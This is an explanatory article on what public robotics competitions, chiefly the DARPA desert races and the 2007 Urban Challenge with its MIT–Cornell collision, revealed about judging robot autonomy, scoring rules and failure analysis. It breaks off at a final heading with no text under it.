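# What public robotics competitions revealed about evaluating autonomy in realistic conditions

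## Why robots are tested in public competitions

In a robotics competition, teams from universities and companies bring their robots to one site to attempt the same task under the organiser's rules. Tasks have included cleaning up a tennis court, playing soccer, driving across a desert and fetching products from a warehouse shelf. AAAI, the American scientific society for artificial intelligence, began holding such contests in 1991. Robot soccer tournaments followed in the mid-1990s, and in 2003 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the United States military, proposed a race for driverless vehicles.

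Robots came to be tested in public competitions partly because of unease about how AI researchers had presented their work. *Robotics competitions as benchmarks for AI research* (Anderson, Baltes and Cheng, 2011) describes how, until the late 1980s, many systems worked only on paper or in small, contrived settings, while their makers told funders that much greater results would come soon. It is harder to exaggerate what a robot can do when it has to work in a real room in front of an audience.

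Most of these events test autonomy, the share of sensing, deciding and acting that a system does without a person's input during a task. Autonomy is hard to judge from outside because a robot that walks up to a door and opens it can look much the same whether its own software or a person in the next room chose the movements.

### Videos, benchmarks and competitions

Most people know robots from videos, which are weak evidence of what a robot can do. *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (Newman, 2026) gives several reasons to distrust demonstrations: the viewer may be watching the one success in a hundred attempts, the scene may be arranged to avoid whatever the robot cannot do, and cuts may hide slowness and mistakes. Viewers often cannot tell whether the robot was acting autonomously or a person was controlling it. *Who's Holding the Controller?* (Token Runner, 2026), from a small website about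 AI, looked at ten videos from robot makers in October 2026. Three, all from Figure, came with a statement that the robot was acting autonomously. Five, from Unitree, Boston Dynamics and UBTECH, came with no statement either way. The sample is small and such statements are weak evidence, but the count gives some idea of how much viewers have to guess.

A laboratory benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of measuring success. RoCKIn's *Benchmarking*, a page by the organisers of a European robot contest, says the method should be repeatable, reproducible, accurate and as objective as possible. Benchmarks do well on repeatability and reproducibility, especially in simulation, where a researcher can run the same task hundreds of times and change one thing at a time. But developers know the test in advance and can fit their systems to it.

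LIBERO is a set of simulated robot-arm tasks that researchers widely use to score vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that take in camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), several models now score between 97% and 99% on it. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on slightly altered scenes. One model, π0, fell from 94.2% to 15.8% when the camera viewpoint changed, and to 6.6% when the arm started from a different pose. Another model scored about as well on one group of tasks when the researchers deleted the instruction. When they changed the instruction from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce, the models mostly still reached for the soup.

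All of this happened in simulation, so simulation itself is not to blame. The models had learned where things stood in scenes that never changed. A benchmark can also expose this if someone other than the developer changes the scene. Some laboratories have started to organise real-robot tests along these lines. *Vision-Language-Action Models* describes one called RoboArena, in which seven institutions with the same type of robot compare pairs of control programs without knowing which is which.

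In a competition, someone else sets the course, the day and the rules. The roboticist Sven Behnke made the case for such tests in *Robot Competitions*, after the 2006 RoboCup soccer championship. He observed that researchers typically report results for their own robot, on tasks they chose, in the lab where they built it, and that a robot shown working once in a video may not work again under slightly looser conditions. A competition forces researchers to leave the lab and perform at a scheduled time. It also makes failure public, which Anderson and colleagues value as a check on self-censorship, since negative results seldom reach the scientific literature.

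Teams usually prepare on their own replica of the competition course. The lab-to-field gap is the drop in performance between the developers' own test site and a site they do not control, and it can be wide. Atkeson, Babu and colleagues complained in *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?* that most robots did poorly once researchers did not control the test.

A competition score covers the whole robot, so when one robot beats another, it is often unclear whether better vision, better planning or a sturdier motor made the difference. Behnke wanted separate tests of subsystems for this reason. According to *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI* (2023), RoCKIn later did something similar, with "task benchmarks" for whole jobs and "functionality benchmarks" for single abilities.

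Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* that competition organisers keep their scenarios structured and reproducible to make comparisons fair, but that such scenarios fall short of real operation. They instead spent three years evaluating robots in a park, a pedestrian underpass and a public library, so they could make only limited numerical comparisons between the three. Competitions fall between benchmarks and everyday operation in both repeatability and realism, and their results are comparable enough to produce a ranking.

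### One door, different amounts of help

Suppose a robot has to get through a closed door. A person in another room watches a screen and uses a controller to move the robot's hand to the handle, close its fingers and pull. This control of a robot's movements by a person at a distance is called teleoperation. An operator is anyone who directs or corrects the robot during a run, which is one scored attempt at the course or task.

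When the software does more of the job, the operator clicks on the door handle in the camera image. The software locates the handle, plans the reach and displays its proposed footsteps, and the operator approves them or moves one. This is supervised autonomy, in which the robot plans and acts while a person sets goals, checks plans and corrects errors. Much of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest in disaster-response tasks, worked roughly like this. Atkeson and colleagues report that operators marked objects in images while software planned the walking and kept the robot balanced. With still less help, the robot would be told only to go into the next room, and nobody would intervene until it arrived.

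An intervention is any remote or physical human action during a run that changes what the system does. The click on the handle counts, and so does a shove from a team member standing on the course. A reset is a physical intervention that returns a fallen or stuck robot to a state from which it can continue, usually at a penalty. Lifting the robot back onto its feet after it falls in the doorway is a reset. Recovery behaviour is what a system does by itself after it detects that it is stuck, blocked or in error. For example, the robot's hand may slip off the handle, and the robot may detect that the door has not moved and try another grip.

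Real incidents can fall under more than one of these terms. At a rehearsal for the Robotics Challenge, a humanoid robot was sidestepping through a door when the protective cage around its head caught on the frame. The robot's software estimated an unexpected sideways force and kept both feet on the ground instead of lifting one. Atkeson and colleagues found that stopping this way gave the remote operator enough time to intervene. A scoresheet that records only whether the robot went through the door would not show that the software detected the error and the operator corrected it.

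### The seven cases

Seven competitions or series supply most of the evidence in what follows. In order of their first event:

- **RoboCup, since 1997.** A yearly championship best known for robot soccer, with further leagues for rescue and household tasks.
- **The DARPA Grand Challenge, 2004 and 2005.** Two races for driverless vehicles through the Mojave Desert.
- **The DARPA Urban Challenge, 2007.** Driverless vehicles in an urban setting, with other traffic and traffic laws.
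- **The DARPA Robotics Challenge, 2013 to 2015.** Robots, many of them humanoid, drive a car, open a door, turn a valve and climb stairs on a mock disaster site.
- **The Amazon Picking Challenge, 2015 to 2017.** Robot arms handle warehouse products.
- **The DARPA Subterranean Challenge, 2018 to 2021.** Robots explore underground spaces.
- **The Beijing humanoid robot races and games, 2025 and 2026.** Humanoid robots run and compete in public sporting events.

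### Five choices in the rules

A score from one of these events means little without the rules behind it, and the rules differ most in five respects.

Competitions differ in how much help people may give the robots. The desert races and RoboCup's humanoid soccer league both banned remote control; in the desert, only the organisers could signal a vehicle to pause or stop. RoboCup's rescue league, in which robots search a mock disaster site for simulated victims, let operators drive. Anderson and colleagues thought this weakened the incentive to build autonomous robots, and that the effect reinforced itself because teams that depended on operators had no reason to want rules favouring autonomy. But when people may help, the contest also tests how well they work with the robot. *Analysis and Perspectives on the ANA Avatar XPRIZE Competition* (2024) credits both RoboCup Rescue and the Robotics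 Challenge with implicitly measuring the quality of operator interfaces.

Rules also determine what teams know beforehand. At Amazon's first contest, in 2015, every team knew the 25 products in advance, but not how they would be arranged on the shelf. *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (Correll, Bekris and colleagues, 2016) describes how each team drew one of five stocking patterns at random ten minutes before its run. Advance knowledge makes a contest feasible, but it also encourages narrow solutions. When RoboCup Rescue replaced flat floors with angled panels in its easiest arena, the change encouraged teams to build for exactly those panels, although the organisers presumably cared about rough ground in general.

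Competitions also differ in how many attempts count. Each finalist in the desert races had one start, while teams in the Robotics Challenge final had runs on two days, and a soccer tournament consists of many matches. One loose cable can decide the ranking when there is only a single attempt. If there are several, the organisers have to choose between counting the best result and counting the total, and counting only the best favours a robot that works half the time.

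Opinions are strongest on how heavily to penalise a robot that needs rescuing. Atkeson and colleagues call it unacceptable for humans to rescue robots, since a disaster robot that needs rescuing is useless. An organiser who took that view would end the run the first time a person touched the robot. Most organisers would like to see how the robot handles the rest of the course, so they allow a reset and impose a time or points penalty. A light penalty yields more evidence about the later tasks, but it also inflates the scores of robots that could not have continued in a real emergency.

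Finally, competitions award points. Amazon's 2015 scheme gave 10 points for taking a target product from a bin where it lay alone, 15 if there was one other product in the bin and 20 if there were more. Teams lost 3 points for dropping the target, 5 for damaging an item and 12 for removing the wrong item. A wrong pick therefore lost more points than an easy correct pick gained, which favoured robots that checked what they were holding. Scoring can also reward the wrong things. In 2005, RoboCup Rescue multiplied the score for a victim if a team detected the victim with several kinds of sensor. An operator could therefore spot the victim through the camera and then gain more points by pointing heat, motion and carbon dioxide detectors at the same spot. Anderson and colleagues object that this rewarded extra hardware instead of adaptability.

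The researchers' own remedy, in a humanoid contest they helped run called HuroCup, was to add up scores from eight events. The same robot had to compete in all of them without human help. Heavy arm motors might help it win the weightlifting, but they would make it top-heavy in the other events.

### How anyone knows what went wrong

Spectators can see that a robot fell. Finding out why takes other evidence, and researchers have relied mainly on four kinds.

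Logs are the most precise records. A robot's computer stores its sensor readings and commands many times a second, which let the team in the doorway incident plot the sideways force against the moment when the foot should have lifted. But a log contains only what the robot could measure or estimate. The Atlas humanoids that several teams used in the Robotics Challenge had no foot sensors for horizontal force, so their logs held no direct measurement of the force that makes a foot slip.

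Observers in the control room can record things that no log or video of the robot contains, such as an operator hesitating, arguing with a colleague or taking over from the software. They learn much less about the software itself. They may see an operator reject a plan but not learn why the software proposed it, and a team under time pressure is unlikely to stop and explain.

Teams' own reports can help explain why their robots failed. Atkeson and colleagues asked teams at the Robotics Challenge to explain their falls, delays and failed tasks, then compared the answers with video. But the reports were voluntary and came from people with reputations at stake. The researchers were also competitors, and they wanted partly to settle a dispute between two Carnegie Mellon University teams about whether haste had made one robot fall. Under these conditions, a team's admission of a programming error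 is fairly credible because the team gains nothing by it, but a claim that the hardware was at fault deserves more caution.

Asking everyone the same survey questions makes the answers easier to compare. After the 2015 Amazon contest, Correll and colleagues sent out 28 questions and received 31 replies from 25 of the 26 teams. However, they sent the questions a few weeks after the event, and members of the same team sometimes disagreed. The researchers averaged their answers, so one "neutral" and one "strongly agree" became "somewhat agree". They also had few successful grasps to compare with the replies, partly because complex robots fail in so many idiosyncratic ways during a single trial outside the lab.

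## The DARPA Grand Challenge desert races of 2004 and 2005

DARPA held the desert races to speed up work on unmanned ground vehicles, because Congress had set a goal of making a third of operational ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. No vehicle covered much more than 5% of the course in the first race, on 13 March 2004, but five completed the course for the second race, on 8 October 2005.

### What people could do before and after the start

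DARPA offered a prize of $1 million in 2004 and $2 million in 2005 for the fastest vehicle to complete the course in less than ten hours. Once a vehicle had started, its team could not help it, even if it got stuck. Agency staff followed each vehicle with a radio stop switch, as DARPA (2006) describes in a report to Congress on the second race.

The vehicles had to follow a list of GPS positions, or waypoints, which DARPA kept secret until shortly before the race. In 2004 each team received a CD about three hours before the start. It held 2,586 waypoints, each with a speed limit and the width of the corridor the vehicle had to stay in. In 2005 each team received the file two hours before its start time, and DARPA had barred teams from the area since 29 July so that nobody could practise on the route.

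People could still do a lot in those hours. *High Speed Navigation of Unrehearsed Terrain* (Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues, 2004) describes how Carnegie Mellon University's Red Team prepared Sandstorm, a converted Hummer. The team had spent months collecting about 650 gigabytes of maps, aerial images and elevation data. When the CD arrived, software drafted a path inside DARPA's corridor, and fourteen people at workstations corrected it section by section. Supervisors then adjusted the speeds to meet their target finishing time. Sandstorm drove fully autonomously during the run, but people had already made many of the driving decisions before the start.

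Before both races DARPA held a qualifying event at a California racetrack. According to Urmson and colleagues, Sandstorm was the only vehicle in 2004 to qualify under the rules as first written, so DARPA must have relaxed the standard for the other fourteen. Sandstorm passed a test of whether it would stop for a moving obstacle, but it did so with software the team had written solely for that test. The software classified gentle hills as obstacles, so the team removed it for the race, and Sandstorm ran in the desert without the ability that had been tested.

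### How fifteen vehicles failed in 2004

The 2004 course was 142 miles long, and Sandstorm went farthest, at 7.4 miles. *2004 Grand Challenge postmortem* (Nagle, 2004) lists how each of the fifteen entries ended, partly in DARPA's own words. Nagle belonged to a rival team that was not in the race. According to this list, only six vehicles got past the first mile.

Three entries failed because of mechanical trouble or a mistake in preparation. Virginia Tech's brakes locked in the start area. The Golem Group's vehicle stopped on a hill at mile 5.2 with a throttle problem, and DARPA disabled it after 50 minutes. The operator of the Blue Team's motorcycle forgot to switch on the gyroscope that kept it upright. The motorcycle fell two seconds after its release, according to Robohub's *DARPA challenge mystery solved and how to handle Robocar failures* (2017).

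Another three vehicles lost the route. Axion Racing's vehicle circled the wrong way in the start area. One of SciAutonics' two entries left the course after three-quarters of a mile and stood still for 90 minutes while its sensors searched for the route. Team Caltech's vehicle veered off at mile 1.3, broke through a fence, turned back towards the road and could not get through the fence a second time.

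Five vehicles ran into things or got caught on them. A high school team's vehicle hit a concrete obstacle at the start, CajunBot brushed a wall on its way out, and CIMAR's vehicle got tangled in wire at mile 0.4. The other SciAutonics entry drove into an embankment after almost seven miles. DARPA paused Team DAD's pickup at mile 6 to let a tow truck pass, and the pickup got stuck on a football-sized rock when it started again.

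TerraMax, a large truck, had the opposite problem. It repeatedly sensed bushes near the road and backed away from them, and it stopped making progress at mile 1.2. Nagle gives no underlying cause for two other entries, one that flipped over in the start area and one that its team withdrew.

Some of these details are uncertain. An Associated Press report in The Washington Times (2004) describes a six-wheeled robot from Louisiana tangled in barbed wire. The Louisiana entry was CajunBot, but Nagle's list has the Florida team CIMAR's vehicle running into wire.

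Thomas Strat, DARPA's deputy manager for the event, saw two opposite weaknesses among the vehicles. Some followed the waypoints very accurately but could not sense obstacles ahead. Others sensed obstacles well but had difficulty following waypoints, or reacted to obstacles that were not there. These false detections result partly from trying not to miss real obstacles. Software that treats every doubtful shape as solid will back away from a bush, but software that ignores doubtful shapes will eventually hit a rock.

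### Sandstorm's 25 minutes

Sandstorm fits neither description. Nagle, judging from outside the team, blamed its crash into "a very clear obstacle" on its laser scanners, which measured the ground one line at a time. The Red Team's logs contradict this explanation, because they show that Sandstorm's sensors had detected the three fence posts it hit in its first eleven minutes.

The fault was in the planning software, which assumed that trails have rough edges running alongside them and handled single posts poorly. At the first gate, it planned a swerve but placed it behind the post instead of in front. The software that shifted the path also reacted too slowly to move the vehicle much. The team already knew of this weakness. Sandstorm pushed against the third post for almost two minutes until the post fell over.

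After 23 minutes Sandstorm hit a boulder, this time mainly because of how the team had prepared its path. The prepared path ran about a metre to the left of the road's centre, and the software could deviate from it only within a corridor that narrowed to one metre. Sandstorm's sensors had found the road, and the vehicle was keeping as far right as the corridor permitted. When the corridor narrowed, it forced the vehicle onto the rough ground. The impact knocked Sandstorm off the trail, but its recovery behaviour worked. It reversed, pointed itself back along the path, overshot the trail once and drove on.

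Less than two minutes later it reached a hairpin bend, where several small errors added up:

1. The prepared path consisted of straight segments, so it changed direction abruptly at the bend.
2. A filter meant to catch a badly aimed laser reacted to the abrupt change and discarded good laser data.
3. Without that data, the software followed GPS positions blindly.
4. GPS error, the angular path and a tendency of the steering software to cut corners all pushed the vehicle the same way, by 1.5 to 2 metres in total.
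5. The left wheels slipped off the edge of the trail, and Sandstorm ended up stuck against a rock.

Sandstorm spun its wheels for 400 seconds, melting the rubber off its front tyres, until DARPA's crew disabled it. Its software could reverse out of trouble on open ground but could not handle this situation. Urmson and colleagues concluded that the compressed schedule forced the team to cut important features and left too little time to verify the software.

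### Five finishers in 2005

For the second race, DARPA received 195 applications and screened them in stages. Its staff graded five-minute videos from 136 teams, visited 118 teams to watch their vehicles drive a 200-metre course, invited 43 to the qualifier, and chose 23 finalists. Most robot videos prove little, but at least two technical staff graded each of these against fixed criteria, and DARPA found afterwards that the scores correlated significantly with performance in the desert.

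Five vehicles completed the 132-mile course, and all but one of the 23 finalists got farther than the best vehicle of 2004.

| Vehicle | Team | Time | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanley | Stanford Racing Team | 6 h 53 min 8 s | 19.1 mph |
| Sandstorm | Red Team (Carnegie Mellon) | 7 h 4 min 50 s | 18.6 mph |
| H1ghlander | Red Team Too (Carnegie Mellon) | 7 h 14 min | 18.2 mph |
| Kat-5 | Gray Team | 7 h 30 min | 17.5 mph |
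| TerraMax | Team TerraMax | 12 h 51 min | 10.2 mph |

TerraMax exceeded the ten-hour limit. DARPA stopped it at sunset, about 80 miles in, and let it finish the next day after it spent the night idling in the desert. DARPA called this the first recorded case of a ground vehicle operating autonomously for more than 24 hours without human intervention, apart from the commands to stop and resume and the addition of five gallons of diesel fuel.

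The other eighteen vehicles stopped for many reasons. Software errors ended several runs. A bug slowed the steering and throttle control on Princeton's vehicle and sent it in circles. CIMAR's vehicle drove into a bush and could not get out because of another bug, in the code for handling blocked paths. MITRE's vehicle, the only one that failed to beat the 2004 distance, stopped after a mile because its sensors registered dust as obstacles. Hardware failures stopped others. Vibration loosened a wire on Team DAD's laser scanner. One of Virginia Tech's two vehicles lost power to its computers when oil sloshed in its generator on a steep hill and triggered the low-oil sensor.

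According to DARPA's report, every vehicle was mechanically capable of finishing and the contest was largely "a software race". That fairly explains how the 2005 field differed from the 2004 one, but a hardware fault such as a loose wire can also end a run.

DARPA's pauses also caused problems for some vehicles. CajunBot's brake motor burned out during a pause of about fifty minutes. Cornell's vehicle rolled against a guard rail when DARPA paused it and could not back away because it had no working software for reversing. The pauses were necessary for safety, but they were also an unplanned test of whether a vehicle could stop and start again, and not every team had prepared for it.

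### How Stanley judged terrain

Stanley was a Volkswagen Touareg with five laser range finders, a colour camera and radar on its roof. In its technical paper, which DARPA printed with its report, the Stanford team argued that an ordinary off-road car could handle the terrain if it stayed on the road and avoided obstacles. The team therefore treated the race as a software problem.

The software combined the sensor readings into a "drivability map" of the ground ahead and used it to set direction and speed. The lasers measured the shape of the ground close to the car. Where they found a smooth surface, the software used the camera's image of that patch as an example of drivable ground and looked for similar colours farther ahead, so it could adapt when the road surface changed. A map also keeps earlier readings, whereas Sandstorm in 2004 had planned from one laser line at a time, so discarding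 a few lines in the hairpin left it driving by GPS alone. After that race, the Red Team concluded that planning from a map was essential.

Stanford's team formed in July 2004 and had a rough version of the whole system driving by December, ten months before the race. By the time the team wrote its paper, its vehicle, Stanley, had driven many hundreds of miles autonomously, and the team stressed that it tested in real desert. A separate group, whose members did not work on the vehicle or its software, ran the tests to a schedule. This arrangement makes it harder for developers to test only what they expect to work. Because the paper predates the race, it cannot show which of these choices affected the result.

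### Better vehicles or an easier course?

DARPA described the progress as going from 5% of the route in 2004 to four finishers within the time limit in 2005. This comparison overstates the improvement, because the hardest terrain came early in the 2004 course and late in the 2005 one. In Route Fifty's *Robot racers* (2004), Strat noted that the 2004 course became considerably harder after the first five miles, with steep, narrow slopes and a switchback. No vehicle got past the first hill. The 2005 course began on a dry lake bed, and its most dangerous stretch, a steep and narrow descent beside a sheer drop, came at the end. A vehicle as good as the 2004 Sandstorm might have covered many more miles on that course before reaching anything like the 2004 hairpin.

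The 2005 course had less climbing than the 2004 course but was harder in other ways. It had more curves, including over fifty turns of at least 90 degrees, and its roads were generally narrower. Vehicles that left the centre of the route often sank into soft sand. Neither course had other traffic, which DARPA added in 2007.

The first mile offers a better comparison between the two races. In 2004, nine of the fifteen entries failed to complete it, even though the ground was fairly flat, so a hill at mile 7 cannot explain those failures. In 2005, all but one of the finalists drove at least seven miles. Some of this difference comes from stricter screening, which can raise the average performance of a field but not that of its best vehicle. DARPA had more applicants in 2005 and watched the vehicles drive at the teams' own sites before inviting them.

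Sandstorm ran in both races, which helps isolate what else changed. In 2004 it covered 7.4 miles in about 25 minutes, or roughly 18 mph, and in 2005 it averaged 18.6 mph over 132 miles. Since the Hummer could already manage that speed in 2004, most of the gain in distance must have come from software, route preparation and testing time. Urmson (2015), in *Progress in Self-Driving Vehicles*, gives some of the credit to aerial imagery, which gave the vehicles some information about the terrain before they reached it.

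Elaborate sensors seem to have mattered less. Tom's Hardware's *Money isn't everything to mastering the Grand Challenge* reported that Kat-5 came from a small team with a small budget and had only three laser units. Yet it finished 16 minutes behind H1ghlander. In 2004, Team DAD's pickup had reached mile 6 using only two colour cameras to sense the terrain. According to Scientific American, professional roboticists had doubted it would get far.

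The improvement in the vehicles was therefore real and large, but the ratio of 132 miles to 7 is no measure of it.

### The fault in H1ghlander's engine

Carnegie Mellon entered two Hummers in 2005, and its team expected the newer one, H1ghlander, to win. H1ghlander started first and led on the road until Stanley passed it near the 100-mile mark, and H1ghlander finished third. Anne Watzman wrote for the university that second place for Sandstorm, the other Hummer, also surprised people because the team had planned for it to go slowly.

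Just after the race, the team's leader, William "Red" Whittaker, blamed a mechanical failure, telling the Duke Chronicle (2005) that it looked like engine trouble but that the team would not know until Monday. A more specific explanation came out at a 2017 reunion of the participants. Robohub, summarising an *IEEE Spectrum* article, reported that someone had recently found a fault in a small electronic controller for the engine's fuel injectors. Pressing on the controller made the engine lose power or fail. H1ghlander had once rolled over, which may have damaged the part.

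The story that the fault took years to identify is broadly right, although the team suspected the engine from the first day. Pressing on the controller reproduced the symptom, which is strong evidence that it was at fault. The evidence is not conclusive, because the test shows the part's condition twelve years after the race, and the link to the rollover is a guess. Robohub gives H1ghlander's margin of defeat as 11 minutes, but that was Sandstorm's margin. H1ghlander finished almost 21 minutes behind Stanley.

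H1ghlander needed to cut its time by about 5% to win, and a working engine could easily have made that difference. The official ranking places Stanford's software first and H1ghlander's third, although the engine fault had nothing to do with how well H1ghlander judged terrain or planned a path. At the qualifier, Stanley, H1ghlander and Sandstorm had each completed every run in nine to eleven minutes, which gave no clear reason to prefer one of the three.

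## The 2007 Urban Challenge and the collision between two driverless cars

DARPA's third contest, the Urban Challenge, moved from the desert to streets with traffic. On 3 November 2007, eleven driverless vehicles drove around a former air force base in Victorville, California, for about six hours. They shared the roads with each other and with human drivers, and had to obey California traffic law. Six of the eleven vehicles finished.

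About four and a half hours into the race, two of those six cars collided at little more than walking pace. One was Skynet, a Chevrolet Tahoe built by Cornell University, and the other was Talos, a Land Rover built by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The crash caused only scrapes. Both cars recorded detailed logs, which the two teams used to reconstruct the collision in a joint study, *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* (Fletcher, Teller and colleagues, 2008).

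### Maps, traffic and chase cars

Of the 89 teams that applied, 35 reached an eight-day qualifying event and 11 reached the final. The final had three missions totalling about 60 miles, and DARPA gave time penalties for driving offences. Between missions, the vehicles returned to their teams, who could reposition them and clean their sensors.

Each team received a digital map of the roads, lanes, junctions and parking spaces. Fletcher and colleagues say it came 24 hours before the race, while DARPA dates it to 1 November, two days before. Teams received the list of checkpoints only five minutes before launch. They therefore had no time to plan the route by hand, which Carnegie Mellon's team had done in 2004, but they could still improve the map. MIT's team added about 100 waypoints so that the lanes matched aerial images. Leonard, How and colleagues explain in *A Perception-Driven Autonomous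 Urban Vehicle* that MIT's car, Talos, could find lanes from a much sparser map and had done so in qualifying. The team added the waypoints to improve its chances once it realised that the final would not test this ability.

Thirty professional drivers in Ford Tauruses supplied the traffic. As in the desert, a DARPA chase vehicle followed each robot, and its driver could pause or disable the robot by radio. A command centre could stop every robot on the course at once.

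### What the pauses did to the record

In *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments*, the paper on the winning vehicle, Urmson reports that three of the six finishers completed the course without human intervention. That count must exclude the several "all pause" orders that Oren (2007) describes in *DARPA Urban Challenge 2007*, an eyewitness report. These remote orders froze the whole field and were interventions too.

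Officials sometimes paused a vehicle before anyone could see how its failure would have ended. TerraMax, the large truck from the desert races, stood still for about twenty minutes while trying to park, then accelerated over a kerb towards a building. Officials stopped it, so we cannot tell from the record whether it would have braked by itself.

Other pauses changed the software's state. During qualifying, Carnegie Mellon's vehicle, Boss, came up behind two parked cars, and its planner found no room to pass. Its recovery software should have set a new goal farther along the road, but a bug put the goal about 30 metres behind the vehicle, and Boss began to back up. DARPA paused it. The pause happened to clear the faulty recovery state, and when Boss got stuck behind the same cars again, the software put the goal in the right place.

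In the final, Boss misjudged the direction of an oncoming robot and was swerving towards a concrete barrier when a course-wide pause interrupted the manoeuvre. After the pause, Boss's software calculated that the vehicle was too close to the barrier to move safely. Boss turned its wheels almost on the spot for about a minute, until its estimate of its own position shifted by 2 centimetres and the software found enough room to drive on.

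Officials also adjusted the finishing times for stoppages, and Talos's timer for lack of progress stopped whenever DARPA paused the car. Stanford's Junior crossed the line first, but Boss won with an adjusted time of 4 hours 10 minutes, about 19 minutes ahead.

At least one vehicle also got physical help. The Register's *Living with robots* (2007) describes Skynet stopping and starting for about 15 minutes, an inch or two at a time, with Junior stuck behind it. DARPA then let Cornell's team onto the course to reset Skynet. The reporter could not see why TerraMax had not received the same help. DARPA may well have had a safety reason, given where the truck was heading, but a discretionary reset helped Skynet reach the finish, while TerraMax was eliminated without one.

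### Seven collisions and close calls

Fletcher and colleagues compiled a list of collisions and near misses between robots from the race webcast and the vehicles' logs.

| Time into race | Robots | What happened | DARPA's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 h | Skynet, XAV-250, Ben | Skynet pulled out to pass a stalled robot and met two others coming the other way | Paused Skynet and XAV-250, then Skynet again |
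| 1 h 30 min | Ben, Knight Rider | Ben changed lanes towards a stationary Knight Rider | Had paused Knight Rider there; paused Ben in time |
| 2 h | Caroline, Talos | Caroline turned left across Talos's path | Paused both as Talos made an emergency stop |
| 3 h | Caroline, Talos | Collision in an open area | Paused both after contact |
| 4 h | Odin, Talos | Talos braked and swerved to avoid Odin | None |
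| 4 h 30 min | Skynet, Talos | Collision at a junction | Paused Talos 0.4 seconds before contact |
| 5 h 20 min | Ben, Talos | Talos turned across Ben's path | None reported |

DARPA helped cause the second incident. Knight Rider had become separated from its chase vehicle, so officials paused it in the right-hand lane to let Ben pass on the left. Ben had already checked that lane and begun to move into it.

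Six of the seven incidents involve a car from MIT or Cornell, the teams that knew their own logs best, so Talos's appearance in five of them does not mean it was the most dangerous vehicle in the race. The list omits Boss's swerve towards the barrier, although another robot set it off. Accounts also differ on the number of collisions. Urmson counts one, and DARPA calls the Skynet crash the first true accident of the day, although Talos had hit Caroline an hour and a half earlier.

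### How Skynet came to reverse

Skynet's driving made little sense to spectators. It pulled out from a stop line onto a one-way road, braked abruptly several times, backed up almost to the line and crept out again. A team member told Oren that a bug in the throttle controller had made the car stall. The logs suggest a different chain of events, starting with the shape of the lane.

Skynet's software built each lane by joining DARPA's GPS waypoints with straight lines and widening them into a polygon. This worked on straight roads and gentle curves, but on a sharp turn the polygon could leave out much of the real lane. At this junction, concrete barriers also took up a large part of the polygon. The software could not plan a path outside the polygon, so a small error in the car's position or in the measured outline of a barrier was enough to make the turn look impossible. The narrow polygon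 also forced Skynet close to the barriers, and its lasers and radars gave more false readings within 1.5 metres of an obstacle.

Most of these errors cleared almost at once, and Skynet only tapped its brakes, but this one lasted longer. The tracking software matched sensor readings to objects partly by random sampling, and a wrong match produced a phantom obstacle partway into the lane. The software deleted the phantom after about two seconds, but the planner's limits took longer to readjust, and the planner classified the lane as blocked.

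That triggered a routine called blockage recovery, which Skynet used ten times during the race. The routine was meant to escalate over several minutes:

1. Check over several planning cycles that the blockage is still there.
2. Reverse, or look for another route.
3. If no other route exists, clear the obstacle map to remove false detections.
4. Widen the lane limits, then ignore obstacles, starting with the smallest.

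The order makes sense because sensors that sometimes produce false detections will eventually produce one that persists, and a car that can never disregard it will stay where it is.

At the junction, the routine backed Skynet up one car length. Skynet then tried the turn again, still in recovery and now ignoring small obstacles. Another small laser error made the path look blocked, so the routine moved to its highest level and dropped the lane limits. The barriers still seemed to be in the way. Cornell's team had ruled out a second reversal at this level to keep the car from going back and forth forever, so Skynet stopped and started a timer.

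Just as Talos pulled out to pass, a slight change in the sensor readings made the path look clear, and Skynet drove forward. Its software disregarded Talos because Talos was outside the lane polygon and did not obstruct the planned path. Recovery had allowed Skynet to leave the polygon, but the software still used the polygon to decide which vehicles mattered. The lasers on Skynet's sides could not measure speed, and Skynet began tracking Talos as a moving object only one second before the crash and did not brake or steer away.

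### Why Talos cut in front

Talos should have queued behind Skynet's chase vehicle, which was waiting in a single-lane approach to the junction, but a bug prevented this. Talos's map penalised driving on the strips between neighbouring lanes, and the software removed those strips where two lanes ran side by side. Here two lanes had merged into one, but the software kept removing the strip beyond the merge, which made the remaining lane 3 metres too wide on the left. The extra width let Talos drive alongside the chase vehicle up to the stop line, where it detected no traffic from the left and pulled out around Skynet.

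Fletcher and colleagues treat the bug as a gap in test coverage that offers few other lessons, and they spend more time on how Talos classified Skynet. MIT's software divided objects into static and moving obstacles without trying to recognise vehicles, and it counted an object as moving only above 3 metres per second. Skynet was moving at about 1.5, so Talos planned a path around what its software represented as a cluster of fixed objects. If Skynet had been moving at more than 3 metres per second, Talos would have marked the ground ahead of Skynet as off limits and given way.

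MIT had good reasons for this design. Until June 2007, Talos tried to identify vehicles. On one test drive, sensor noise made it briefly lose track of a car at a junction. When the car reappeared, the software gave it a new identification number, treated it as a new arrival and let Talos go out of turn. The team then gave up on labelling vehicles. The speed threshold addressed a separate problem, which was that fixed objects could seem to move because Talos's sensors picked up different parts of them as it drove. A patch of wall seen through a gap could register as a car driving in the opposite direction. A high threshold removed most of these false cars, but also real cars that were moving very slowly.

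Cornell's team also had to group noisy sensor readings into objects, but it accepted the opposite error from MIT's. Its software estimated objects and their motion even when the evidence was weak, so it sometimes detected objects that did not exist. As a result, Cornell's car reversed because of a false obstacle, while MIT's car failed to predict the motion of the vehicle directly beside it.

Talos's emergency plan then made the crash harder to avoid. Its planner normally kept a set of possible paths, each ending in a safe stop. To enter the new lane at an acceptable angle, Talos had to steer right, towards Skynet. As Skynet rolled forward, it closed the gap between itself and the lane boundary on Talos's left, and 0.55 seconds before impact the planner ran out of safe paths. The emergency plan was to brake as hard as possible and keep the steering from the last workable path, so Talos turned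 into Skynet as it braked. There was open road beyond the boundary, and Fletcher and colleagues conclude that in an emergency the planner should have relaxed the lane limit and put avoiding a collision first.

### Why the tests missed it

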